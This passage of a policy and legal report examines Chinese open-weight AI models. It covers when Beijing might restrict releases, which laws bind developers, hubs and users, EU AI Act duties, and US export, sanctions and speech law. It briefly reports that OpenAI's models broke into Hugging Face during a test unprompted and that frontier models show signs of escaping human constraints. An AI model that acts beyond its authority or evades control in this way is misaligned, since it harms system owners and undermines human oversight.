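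Officials have since sounded more worried about AI in general. On 3 November, according to the news site ifeng, the state planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. The same month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, ran an essay on global AI governance warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. A national AI law would be an obvious place to set out tiers like Chen's, but the agency's announcement does not show that officials have adopted them.

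### What Beijing can stop

The export catalogue gives the Commerce Ministry a legal way to block a release. The ministry can refuse a licence or move a technology from the restricted list to the banned one, and it says it will keep adjusting the catalogue as technology develops. China's rules on generative AI mostly deal with services inside the country, including their political censorship, so they are less useful for stopping an upload to a foreign site. But officials may not need a specific rule. The July meetings show how easily they can call in the leading companies, and few Chinese executives would publish a model after a minister had asked them not to.

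None of this works on files already abroad. Beijing could order Moonshot to delete its pages on Hugging Face, but everyone else's copies would remain. The ministries accept this in their draft, which excludes technology that is already public. A Chinese ban would therefore take effect gradually, as companies running K3.1 Pro got no successor and moved to something like Amazon's Ergo or a closed model.

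### What might change Beijing's mind

Webster expects officials to curb open releases when they see security risks that they cannot reduce by other means and that outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. Webster considers four ways this might happen.

Webster thinks Beijing is unlikely to ban open releases over the popular theory that dissidents will use the models to organise against the Communist Party. People in China have to verify their identity to use the large online platforms, the state watches those platforms closely, and developers train some political discipline into the models. Webster also notes that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. This point is weaker, since a small Qwen model runs on a laptop and writes good leaflets. But a dissident's main problem is reaching people without getting caught, and a language model is little help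 with that. Stopping exports would also be an odd response to unrest at home. Officials worried about dissidents would look first at ModelScope, since China already blocks Hugging Face.

Cyber attacks are a more plausible trigger. American and British government testers rated recent Chinese models well behind the best American ones at attacking software, but K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits. Publishing a model as capable as Mythos would arm criminals and hostile states, some of whom might attack China. Webster expects that a disaster abroad caused by a Chinese model would bring recriminations like those over Covid. Still, China was already vulnerable to foreign hackers, and Webster argues that a new model makes a real difference only to attackers who already have the skill, computing power and motive and need only a better model.

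There may be more such attackers than this suggests. A senior engineer at Z.ai made a similar argument to Cheung and Wang, saying that most people lack the computing power to do serious harm with these models. But Hyperstack's set-up for K3 costs $64 an hour, which many criminal gangs could afford. Attackers may also need less skill. In July OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test without anyone directing them to, although they were using a wealthy laboratory's computers.

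Beijing may have to decide about this soon. Barry estimates that in October the leading open-weight model was six to seven months behind models on public sale in computer security. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, so on the same lag a Chinese company could have an equivalent ready to publish around the start of 2027. It may take longer, because Mythos is stronger in this field than the models Barry used. In October the Commerce Ministry highlighted two examples of AI controls, on malicious code and vulnerability discovery, which suggests that officials are thinking about the same danger.

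The third possibility is a demonstration that an open model could help someone design a dangerous virus. This might alarm Chinese leaders, but Webster notes that they could respond without ending open releases. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data or train a model to refuse. Refusals are poor protection in an open-weight model, because a user can retrain it until it complies. Officials who took the danger seriously would therefore have to rely mainly on removing the dangerous material from the training data, and if they doubted that this worked, they would have little choice but to keep the weights private. Huang Li, a Chinese scholar with state research funding, has already proposed banning the release of weights that could help people make biological or chemical weapons.

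Finally, Webster suggests that Beijing can learn from American accidents. Because American models are ahead, any new kind of accident will probably happen to an American company first, and Chinese officials can then block their own companies' next releases if they need to. In August, Webster put the American lead at roughly six months. By December it was about three months on Raschka's general index, which leaves much less time to investigate an accident, agree on a response and write a rule. An accident at an American company also serves as a warning only for models that nobody has published yet. The Hugging Face attack seems to have changed little, since Moonshot published K3's weights six days after OpenAI admitted responsibility.

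### Whether dependence is the plan

Some analysts think Beijing deliberately supports open models rather than just tolerating them until they become dangerous. The House chairmen believe it uses them to make other countries dependent. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the commission that advises Congress on China, describes a country "organized around open development and rapid deployment", with sustained state support. Cheung and Wang call Beijing's choice "a calculated strategy".

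Their most striking evidence comes from Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, who wrote in June that countries which adopt Chinese open models as a public good will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that come with them. Zhang called this "using technology to carry rules". Zhang's comments and the state researchers' writing on "high-stickiness ecosystem binding" show that people close to the Chinese state have thought about other countries' dependence on Chinese models and like the idea. They do not show that these people planned the releases, because professors often credit their government's policies with more strategy than they contain.

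The companies' history also suggests that the state did not plan the open releases. If it had been directing companies towards them, Z.ai probably would not have kept its best model closed in 2024, and Baidu would have released open models before R1 made doing so fashionable. More likely, DeepSeek took a commercial risk that succeeded, other companies copied it, and the government saw the benefits and made open release part of its foreign policy. Beijing can still gain leverage from an opportunity it did not plan, so the chairmen's worry still applies.

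The two accounts lead to different predictions about when the releases will stop. If Webster is right, Beijing will act after a frightening discovery, and will probably restrict only the most capable models. If the chairmen are right, Beijing will wait until foreign companies find it hard to switch to other models, then close its models or charge for them without any new danger. Outsiders could easily confuse the second case with an ordinary business decision. When Alibaba kept its best Qwen 3.6 model to itself, Webster thought it most likely wanted to sell more cloud services.

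## Whose law applies to the files, the host and the user

The Chinese government can stop Moonshot from publishing its next model, but it has little power over a copy of K3 that a bank already runs in Frankfurt. German and European law govern what the bank does with that copy, and American law governs the hub it downloaded the copy from. Governments can usually enforce their orders only against people, companies and machines within their reach, so a user's legal position depends heavily on who runs the model.

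### Who can compel whom

A customer in Frankfurt who uses the developer's own app or API deals directly with a Chinese company, and Chinese authorities can demand the customer's prompts from it. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), also applies because it covers companies anywhere that offer services to people in the EU, but it is harder to enforce. DeepSeek has no offices outside China, according to Italy's competition authority (AGCM, 2025), so European regulators have no local staff to question and probably no local assets to seize.

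If the customer uses an inference provider in California, American courts and agencies can demand any prompts that the provider has stored. The CLOUD Act of 2018 extends this to data that American companies hold abroad, including prompts stored in a Frankfurt data centre. The customer remains responsible under the GDPR for any personal data it sends.

China has no direct power over the provider unless the provider is Chinese. Alibaba runs cloud data centres in Europe, for example, and officials in Hangzhou could press the parent company for data that a subsidiary holds. Stanford HAI considers the risk of Chinese state access much lower with a trusted host, but not for customers of Chinese cloud companies.

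A bank that runs K3 on its own machines answers mainly to the authorities where it operates. If it rents the machines from an American cloud company, American authorities can also order that company to hand over whatever data it can access.

| Who | Typical location | Who can compel them | What an order can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Beijing or Hangzhou | Chinese authorities; foreign regulators in law, but often not in practice | Disclose data from its own service; change or withhold future models |
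| Hub | New York, for Hugging Face | American authorities; European ones for what it offers in the EU | Remove a model's page and files; disclose account records |
| Inference provider | California | American authorities; European privacy regulators if it serves people in the EU | Disclose stored prompts; stop offering the model |
| Company using the model | Frankfurt | German and EU authorities | Disclose or delete data; stop using the model |

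### What Chinese law can demand of a developer

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and lets intelligence agencies ask them for help. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical assistance to the police and security services. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, companies must cooperate when those services seek data for national security or criminal investigations. Chinese officials have argued that the intelligence law requires only lawful cooperation and does not make companies spy abroad. But a Chinese company would have little chance of resisting a secret request, because the courts are not independent of the Communist Party.

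These powers matter a great deal to people who use DeepSeek's own chatbot. In *DeepSeek and the China data question*, the law professor Christakis quotes the company's privacy policy, which says DeepSeek will "directly collect, process and store" personal data in China. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) warns that Chinese authorities have "extensive access rights" to personal data that Chinese companies hold.

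But these laws can only make a company hand over what it has or do what it can do. When a hospital runs R1 on its own server, DeepSeek has no prompts to give Chinese agents and no password to the hospital's machines. Christakis likewise concludes that self-hosting removes exposure to Chinese disclosure laws. The same is true when an American provider runs the model, as long as it does not pass prompts or logs to the developer.

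The state can still use a developer in other ways. Officials could ask DeepSeek for its training data, a list of weaknesses it has found in its models, or changes to the next release. A customer can also weaken its own protection, for instance by sending Moonshot error reports that contain real prompts or letting Moonshot's engineers log in to fix a problem.

China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. A European regulator that wants records from DeepSeek's servers in China may therefore need the Chinese government's permission as well as DeepSeek's cooperation.

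### How privacy regulators treated DeepSeek

In early 2025 DeepSeek's app and the weights of R1 were both spreading quickly, but privacy regulators acted almost entirely against the app and the website. Christakis counts investigations in 13 European jurisdictions. Companies with an EU office normally deal with one lead authority, but DeepSeek had no EU office, so each country could act separately.

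Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted first, asking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 what personal data it collected and whether it stored them in China. The *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the order issued two days later, records DeepSeek's reply that it had not entered the Italian market, that it had removed its app from the Italian stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Garante found that registered users could still log in through the website, and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The breaches it listed included poor information for users, inadequate security for data stored in China, and the lack of an EU representative.

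The order names two DeepSeek companies and covers processing "in the context of the DeepSeek service". It does not mention the weights or Microsoft, which had added R1 to its Azure catalogue the day before. An Italian company could keep using R1 through Azure or on its own server, under the ordinary rules for handling personal data.

*DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that the ban on DeepSeek handling Italian users' data was still in force a year later. The ban has not kept Italians off the website. AGCM, a separate Italian authority, was investigating whether DeepSeek properly warned users about false answers. In December 2025 it described the web chat as accessible from Italy, and its own staff had used it on 10 December. DeepSeek promised permanent warnings and full terms of use in Italian, which AGCM found adequate.

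South Korea got further by negotiating. Its Personal Information Protection Commission wrote to DeepSeek on 31 January 2025, about two weeks after the service launched there. The commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts without their consent to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, an affiliate of ByteDance. DeepSeek suspended new downloads on 15 February, but existing users kept access. DeepSeek blocked the transfers on 10 April, accepted the commission's recommendations later that month, and resumed downloads on 28 April. Christakis and Raj report that the commission planned follow-up inspections at least twice a year.

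DeepSeek's greater cooperation in Korea has been attributed partly to the commission's record of tough enforcement. In earlier cases the commission had ordered companies to destroy AI models trained on unlawful data. That threat may work on a company that holds the only copies of its model, but destroying DeepSeek's own copy of R1 would not have affected the copies on other people's computers.

On 6 May 2025, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection asked DeepSeek to remove its apps from the German app stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for doing so. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June, the Commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries. Both companies refused to block it. The Commissioner's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, says the Commissioner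 will challenge the refusals through the companies' complaint procedures and might then try out-of-court dispute settlement.

Christakis thinks Berlin chose the wrong tool. According to *From Transfers to Takedowns*, the Cross-Border Data Forum's summary of the argument, an Article 16 notice only informs a platform of an alleged violation, whereas an Article 9 order is binding and can be appealed. Christakis also doubts that the case involves an illegal "transfer", because European guidelines do not use that term when a foreign company collects data directly from users. The first objection is strong, and the refusals support it. The second is less conclusive, because Berlin also complains that DeepSeek passes the data to other Chinese companies that process it on its behalf. That step could count as a transfer even if the original collection does not.

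Luxembourg's data protection authority came closest to acting against the files. In February 2025 it advised people not to install DeepSeek's model and configuration files on their systems, but the advice was not binding. Regulators had a good legal reason to concentrate on the chatbot service. The GDPR places most duties on whoever decides why and how to process personal data. DeepSeek fills that role for its chatbot, but when a company hosts the model itself, the company does.

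### When the EU AI Act covers a Chinese model

Unlike the GDPR, the EU's AI Act regulates models directly. It imposes duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that develops it and places it on the EU market. An inference provider, in this report's sense, is usually not a provider under the Act. The European Commission considers a model general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and took more than 10²³ operations to train. A language model with 8 billion parameters passes that threshold after training on about 2 trillion tokens, so most well-known Chinese models qualify.

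A developer places a model on the EU market when it first makes the model available there in the course of business, even for free. The Act's preamble lists direct downloads as one way to do this, so uploading a model to Hugging Face for Europeans to download would normally count. The developer, not Hugging Face, is the provider. DeepSeek's argument to Italy that it had not entered the Italian market would probably not help it here.

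The Act's duties apply from the start to models that reached the market after 2 August 2025, such as K3. Developers of older models, such as the original R1, have until August 2027 to comply. Developers who publish under a free and open-source licence have fewer duties, unless their model poses a "systemic risk".

| Duty of the provider | Closed model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
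|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the Commission | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy on respecting copyright | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety testing, risk reduction and incident reports | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

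To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's architecture and instructions for use as well as its weights, and may not make money from the release, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines also exclude licences that require separate commercial terms for some uses or above a certain number of users. DeepSeek's MIT licence and the Apache licence on many Qwen models should qualify, but K3's licence may well not, because it places conditions on large commercial uses.

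Even the developer of a fully open model has to publish a summary of its training content. The gaps in Nvidia's catalogue entry for K3 do not prove a breach, since Moonshot could publish the summary elsewhere. A European company should look for it before building a product on the model.

### Why the largest open models lose the exemption

The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk. The exemption for open-source models makes sense for documentation, because outsiders can learn a good deal from an open release. It makes much less sense for safety duties, because publishing a dangerous model does not make it less dangerous. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms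 that open-source developers of models with systemic risk must take steps to ensure safety and security.

DeepSeek's V3 was probably below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. At six operations per active parameter per token, its 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens come to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Moonshot's larger K3 would reach the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, only slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3. K3 is quite likely to be over it, but Moonshot has not published the figure needed to confirm this.

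If K3 is over the limit, Moonshot must meet the full set of duties, including appointing a representative in the EU. Some of these duties are poorly suited to an open-weight model. Moonshot can test K3 before release and describe the risks, but it cannot monitor what self-hosting users do or correct their copies if it later discovers a serious problem.

### When a European company becomes the provider

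Most European companies that use a Chinese model do not become its provider. A company that builds a customer service program on Qwen may have duties for the program, while Alibaba remains responsible for the model. But according to CADE, a company may become a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Anyone fully retraining V3 would need about 5 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, far more than ordinary fine-tuning on legal texts or government forms uses.

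The calculation is harder for a model like K3, whose training data are undisclosed. If a company cannot find out or estimate the original computing power, the guidelines instead use a third of the 10²⁵ threshold for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for any other model. The lower figure is about 3.3 × 10²², which a large company could conceivably reach by retraining a mid-sized model. A company that exceeds the applicable figure has duties only for its own changes.

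A licence can shift responsibility for a model from its developer to a company that uses it. Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan models exclude the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. If a German company downloads one of these models anyway, builds it into a program and sells the program in Europe, the original developer would normally be the model's provider. But if the developer has clearly excluded such use, the company that brings the model to the EU becomes the provider instead, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025).

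The German company would then have to summarise training data it has never seen and, if the model is large enough, assess its systemic risks. It would also be using the model without a valid licence. The rule gives cautious developers an easy way to avoid the Act, since they can publish a model worldwide and add a sentence to the licence excluding Europe. A European buyer should therefore read the licence first. The guidelines are not binding, as Freshfields points out, and a court could interpret the Act differently, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

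### Representatives, the code of practice and fines

Prighter, a company in Vienna, has been DeepSeek's EU representative under the GDPR since May 2025. DeepSeek told the Greek data protection authority about the appointment on 28 May, a week after an interim ruling in Greece. The AI Act requires a separate mandate. It is unclear whether any Chinese developer has given one, because a representative has to show its mandate to the Commission on request but does not have to publish it.

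The Commission also offers a voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. The first signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, but no Chinese company. Developers that don't sign can show compliance in other ways, but they have to persuade the Commission that their methods are good enough.

In the first year the Commission relied on informal cooperation with developers, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules. It can demand documents, test a model, and require the developer to reduce risks, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

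These powers were four months old in early December, and they will probably work better on some Chinese companies than on others. Alibaba sells cloud services in Europe and could lose that business. DeepSeek has no European office, gives its weights away, and kept serving Italians after Italy banned it from processing their data. The Commission could fine DeepSeek, but it would have difficulty collecting the money.

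### What a hub has to do about the files it hosts

American law asks fairly little of Hugging Face. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most civil liability for material that others upload. It does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property. For copyright, a separate law protects a host that removes infringing files promptly after a proper notice. Neither law requires the company to inspect each of its 3 million models before publishing it. (The US government's national security powers over hosts are a separate matter.)

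The DSA takes a similar approach for users in the EU. A host is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, but must act quickly once it does. It must have a procedure for handling notices from anyone who reports such content. If it removes a model, it must give the uploader its reasons, and larger platforms must also offer a way to complain. The strictest rules start at 45 million monthly users in the EU, well above Hugging Face's worldwide total of more than 18 million users.

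Hugging Face's own rules go further than the law requires. They prohibit malware, harassment, sexual material involving children and content published without the necessary consent, among other things. Users can report a repository on its page. Staff can then restrict access, disable the files or ask the uploader to make changes. The rules do not exclude models because of the developer's nationality.

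In June 2022 Hugging Face used these powers to disable downloads of GPT-4chan, a probably legal language model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from an extremist message board. It acted within days and without a court order, but its decision applied only to its own site, and copies continued to circulate elsewhere.

A European authority could also try Berlin's approach on a model page by sending Hugging Face a notice under the DSA. The DSA's definition of illegal content includes material that breaks EU law because of a related activity, and the authority could argue that this covers a model whose developer ignores the AI Act. But Apple and Google have already refused such a notice about an app with a fairly clear privacy problem. Hugging Face would have at least as much reason to refuse one that depended on an estimate of the number of operations used to train the model.

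### What courts and regulators have not settled

Lawyers still disagree about whether model weights contain personal data. Models can memorise names and addresses from their training text, so a company that only stores K3 might be processing personal data about thousands of people. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that storing a language model does not count as processing personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, said later that year that the answer depends on how likely it is that someone could extract the data.

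The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection warns that removing one person's data may require deleting or retraining the whole model. For a published model, that would mean deleting every copy, which no authority could carry out. An authority could, however, order a particular bank in Berlin to delete its copy. That would go further than the Italian and Korean measures against DeepSeek, which did not apply to the weights. The Board has also told companies to check, before they use a model, whether its developer trained it unlawfully. With most Chinese models they have little to check, because the developers do not publish their training data.

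Whether weights count as personal data also matters to the hubs that host them. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Russmedia, the operator of an online marketplace, over an advertisement that contained a woman's personal data. Before the ruling, hosts could generally assume that they were not liable for illegal material until someone told them about it. Tech Policy Press' *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech* expects national courts to become more willing to accept that this protection does not apply in privacy cases and that hosts must check uploads in advance. If weights do count as personal data, someone could make the same argument against Hugging Face, which would have no practical way to check what a model with 2.8 trillion parameters has memorised.

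Italian authorities also disagree about whether the DSA covers chatbots. The communications regulator told AGCM that it covers DeepSeek because DeepSeek works like a search engine. AGCM replied that searching the web is optional, and that people also use the chatbot to write poems or solve mathematical problems. If the communications regulator is right, a European company offering a K3 chatbot with web search might have to follow the DSA too, even though Moonshot has no role in the service.

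In the United States, the inference provider's legal position is the least certain. Section 230 protects companies from liability for information that others provide, but a provider's own servers compute each answer. Courts have not settled whether the protection extends to text a model generates. If it does not, someone harmed by an answer from Kimi could find it much easier to sue the provider in California than the developer in Beijing.

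## Whether a government can restrict weights that are already public

Axios reported on 20 July 2026 that the Trump administration was again considering four measures against Chinese open-weight models after Moonshot presented Kimi K3. The administration had also considered them in 2025. Three are discussed above: Entity List designations, a security advisory, and an order making American companies responsible for the security of the Chinese models they host. The fourth was a set of draft Commerce Department rules that would have used the department's supply-chain powers against the models.

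By early December the administration had apparently applied none of these measures to published weights. American law gives officials clearer power over exports and payments than over free downloads, and an order can affect only copies held by someone the US government can punish.

### What became of the options

Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked all four measures in 2025, according to Axios. Some of them, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left by the time K3 appeared, and national security hawks had more influence. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, says the president's chief of staff and the treasury and commerce secretaries then spent weeks debating stronger action, including sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business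 with the Chinese developers. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, they turned to making American models more competitive.

In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing powerful closed models before release. The framework explicitly does not restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at a lobbying firm, told Axios that limits on Chinese models were "still being negotiated separately".

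The administration came closest to acting through the Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a panel of officials from several departments had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that some new listings seemed certain. Zhou found that none had been made over distillation by mid-October.

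On 24 November the Commerce Department added Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex and six companies linked to the data centre operator Megaspeed to its export blacklist. Officials suspected them of diverting advanced AI chips to China (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*, 2026). Alibaba says Apex "never diverted" restricted chips and will fight the listing (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*, 2026). The case is about hardware and changes nothing for people who download Qwen.

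| Option | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Entity List | Z.ai has been on it since January 2025; officials have held off on DeepSeek |
| Supply-chain rules | Commerce circulated a draft in summer 2025 but has apparently not published it |
| Security advisory | The September 2026 advisory deals with distillation and advises American AI developers, not users of Chinese models |
| Liability for hosts | No order; in November officials were considering a disclosure rule |
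| Sanctions and a cloud ban | Officials discussed both in summer 2026, then backed off |

One of Axios's sources described the real policy as "slower and more durable" than a ban. It consisted of procurement rules, threats of listing, and public pressure on American companies that use Chinese models.

### Export controls

Export controls restrict what leaves a country, but an American company that downloads K3 is importing it. An article in Just Security calls it "puzzling" to apply export controls to imports. Export controls fit an American model such as Amazon's Ergo more naturally, but they have little effect after publication because the US export regulations generally exclude technology and software that anyone can get from a public website.

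The Biden administration kept that principle when it wrote the first American controls on model weights, in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the controls initially applied to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* confirms that open-weight models were exempt. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, so a strong open release anywhere could free some closed models from control. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule.

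The order that made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 shows how powerful export controls can be when one company controls access to a model. The order's legal basis is disputed. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that a worldwide licence requirement for every foreign person is unprecedented on the grounds the Commerce Department gave, and reports that an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued. Two years earlier, the Republican congressman Michael McCaul had said that the department lacked "clear legal authority to control the export of AI systems", and proposed a law to grant that authority (WTTL's *AI Export Controls Act Clears House Committee*). Even if the order was lawful, a similar one against Amazon would not affect the copies of Ergo that people outside the United States have already downloaded.

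Export controls can still delay the next Chinese model. In November the Commerce Department's export control bureau issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for chips used in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot may therefore find it harder to train a successor to K3.1 Pro, but anyone can still download K3.1 Pro. Khawam argues more generally that export controls on open-weight models work only at the right chokepoints.

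### What the Entity List did to Z.ai

Z.ai has been on the Entity List since January 2025 under its old name, Zhipu. American companies need a licence to send it chips, software or technology covered by the export regulations, but not to download a public file from it.

Z.ai uploaded GLM-4.5 to Hugging Face six months after the listing and has published several stronger models since. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that the weights of Z.ai's newest model are publicly available and that NIST, the US standards agency, rated it more capable at cyber operations than any other open-weight model yet released. American companies have also worked openly with Z.ai's weights, as Nvidia and Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2.

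Z.ai's experience suggests that Americans can still get a Chinese laboratory's published weights after it is listed, although Axios wrote that listing other Chinese laboratories would effectively cut off American access to them without a licence. A listing can still worry cautious companies. For example, an engineer at an American host who sends Z.ai unpublished technical advice about running GLM might be exporting controlled technology, and some companies would rather avoid the model than train staff to recognise such cases. Over several years, a shortage of American chips could also slow Z.ai's research. So far, neither effect has kept its models off the market.

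### Supply-chain rules

The Commerce Department has a more suitable power over imports under its information and communications technology and services (ICTS) rules. These let the department block or set conditions on transactions in technology from companies under the jurisdiction of foreign adversaries, which include China. The department must find that the technology may pose an "undue or unacceptable risk", according to the summary in the Federal Register (2024).

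The rules are broad enough to cover much of what people do with K3. A transaction can include acquiring, importing, installing or using the technology, as well as hosting applications for consumers to download. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) notes that the rules can also cover free services, licensing deals and work inside a single company. The transaction must involve a person or property subject to American jurisdiction, but that is easy to show for Hugging Face, Airbnb or a data centre in Virginia.

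In June 2024 the Commerce Department used these rules to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software to Americans or sending them updates. Customers could legally keep running the copies they had, but antivirus software without updates soon becomes useless. A similar order against Moonshot would achieve much less, because K3 keeps working without help from its developer. To restrict the use of K3, the department would have to direct its order at the hub, the inference providers or the users.

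### Whether weights are "informational materials"

The ICTS rules also have a legal weakness. AGORA's copy of the rules lists their main legal basis as the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president restrict foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. In 1988 Congress barred presidents from using the act to regulate imports or exports of "information or informational materials", directly or indirectly, and in 1994 it extended the exemption to all formats and means of transmission. The act's examples include publications, films, photographs, compact discs, artworks and news feeds, and the list is explicitly incomplete.

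This exemption defeated the first attempt to ban TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. In 2020 the Trump administration used IEEPA to forbid American app stores and hosting companies to deal with it. Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked the ban on downloads hours before it took effect and blocked the remaining restrictions that December. The government argued that it was regulating only business transactions, but Nichols found that it was indirectly regulating the videos Americans exchanged with people abroad, which the exemption forbids. A federal judge in Pennsylvania reached a similar conclusion in a case brought by three TikTok creators. Both decisions were preliminary, and President Biden withdrew Trump's order in 2021 before any appeals court settled the question.

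The wording of the exemption supports the argument that it covers public weights. A model file is a list of numbers that the developer publishes to everyone, and the exemption applies regardless of format. Treasury regulations usually deny the exemption to material that is not complete at the time of the transaction, such as a book that a publisher commissions from an Iranian author. K3's weights are already complete when someone downloads them. An agreement for Moonshot to build a custom model for an American bank would be much harder to defend.

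The government has a better argument in the purpose of the exemption, which Congress intended to let Americans get foreign books, films and news. People run K3's weights to write code or answer customers, not to learn what Moonshot thinks, so a court might consider the weights closer to machinery than to a magazine. TikTok is also an imperfect precedent, since the judges were protecting the videos that people shared through the app and did not have to decide whether the app's own code was exempt.

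No court has decided whether a government can restrict model weights that are already public. Judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so the Commerce Department could not win simply by showing that its interpretation was reasonable. It would have a better chance if it restricted a particular use instead of downloads, such as running Chinese models in the control room of a power station, because it could then argue that it was regulating equipment, not information.

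Congress could also change the law. In September 2024 the House passed H.R. 8361, a sanctions bill that would have made it easier to restrict informational materials, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Legislative Update*. The bill did not become law.

### Sanctions and software that nobody controls

The Treasury could instead use IEEPA to sanction Moonshot itself. The strictest sanctions freeze a company's American assets and forbid Americans to deal in property in which it has an interest. They would quickly stop American payments for Moonshot's API, but it is less clear that they would cover a free copy of K3.

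In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that IEEPA gave the Treasury no power to block some of the programs that ran Tornado Cash, because they were not property. Nobody, including their creators, could still alter the programs, remove them or stop others from using them. The Treasury had sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency and that North Korean hackers had used. It lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

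Similarly, a model's developer cannot withdraw published copies or stop anyone from running them. But Moonshot has kept more of an interest in K3 than anyone had in those programs. According to Notebookcheck, K3's licence requires companies that sell access to the model and have more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. Products with more than 100 million monthly users must display the model's name. The Treasury could argue that a company claiming such rights still has property to block. Moonshot's claim depends partly on whether copyright protects weights, which courts have not settled. DeepSeek's MIT licence requires little more than including the licence notice with copies, so the government's argument would be weaker for its models.

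Sanctions would therefore be most effective against the inference providers that sign agreements with Moonshot. Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees that they had no commercial agreements with Chinese model developers and had not paid any of them, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The Treasury has no payments from either company to stop. The exemption for informational materials also applies to sanctions. *Van Loon* binds only federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

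The article in Just Security proposes leaving alleged theft to the International Trade Commission, an American agency that can keep infringing goods out of the country. The advantage is that an accuser such as Anthropic would have to prove its case. But the commission probably cannot stop a download. In a 2015 case about digital designs for dental braces sent from Pakistan, a federal appeals court ruled that the commission's power over imported "articles" covers physical objects and not electronic data.

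### The free-speech cases

Congress could avoid the trouble with IEEPA by passing a separate law against Chinese models, but the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, would still apply. As a foreign company operating abroad, Moonshot has few if any First Amendment rights, but American users and hosts could sue. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver communist publications from abroad, because the requirement interfered with their right to receive the publications.

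The dispute over weights starts with two encryption cases from the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the US government treated publication as an export that required a licence. A federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein in 1999 because cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The court later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but never issued a new ruling because the government gave way. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech.

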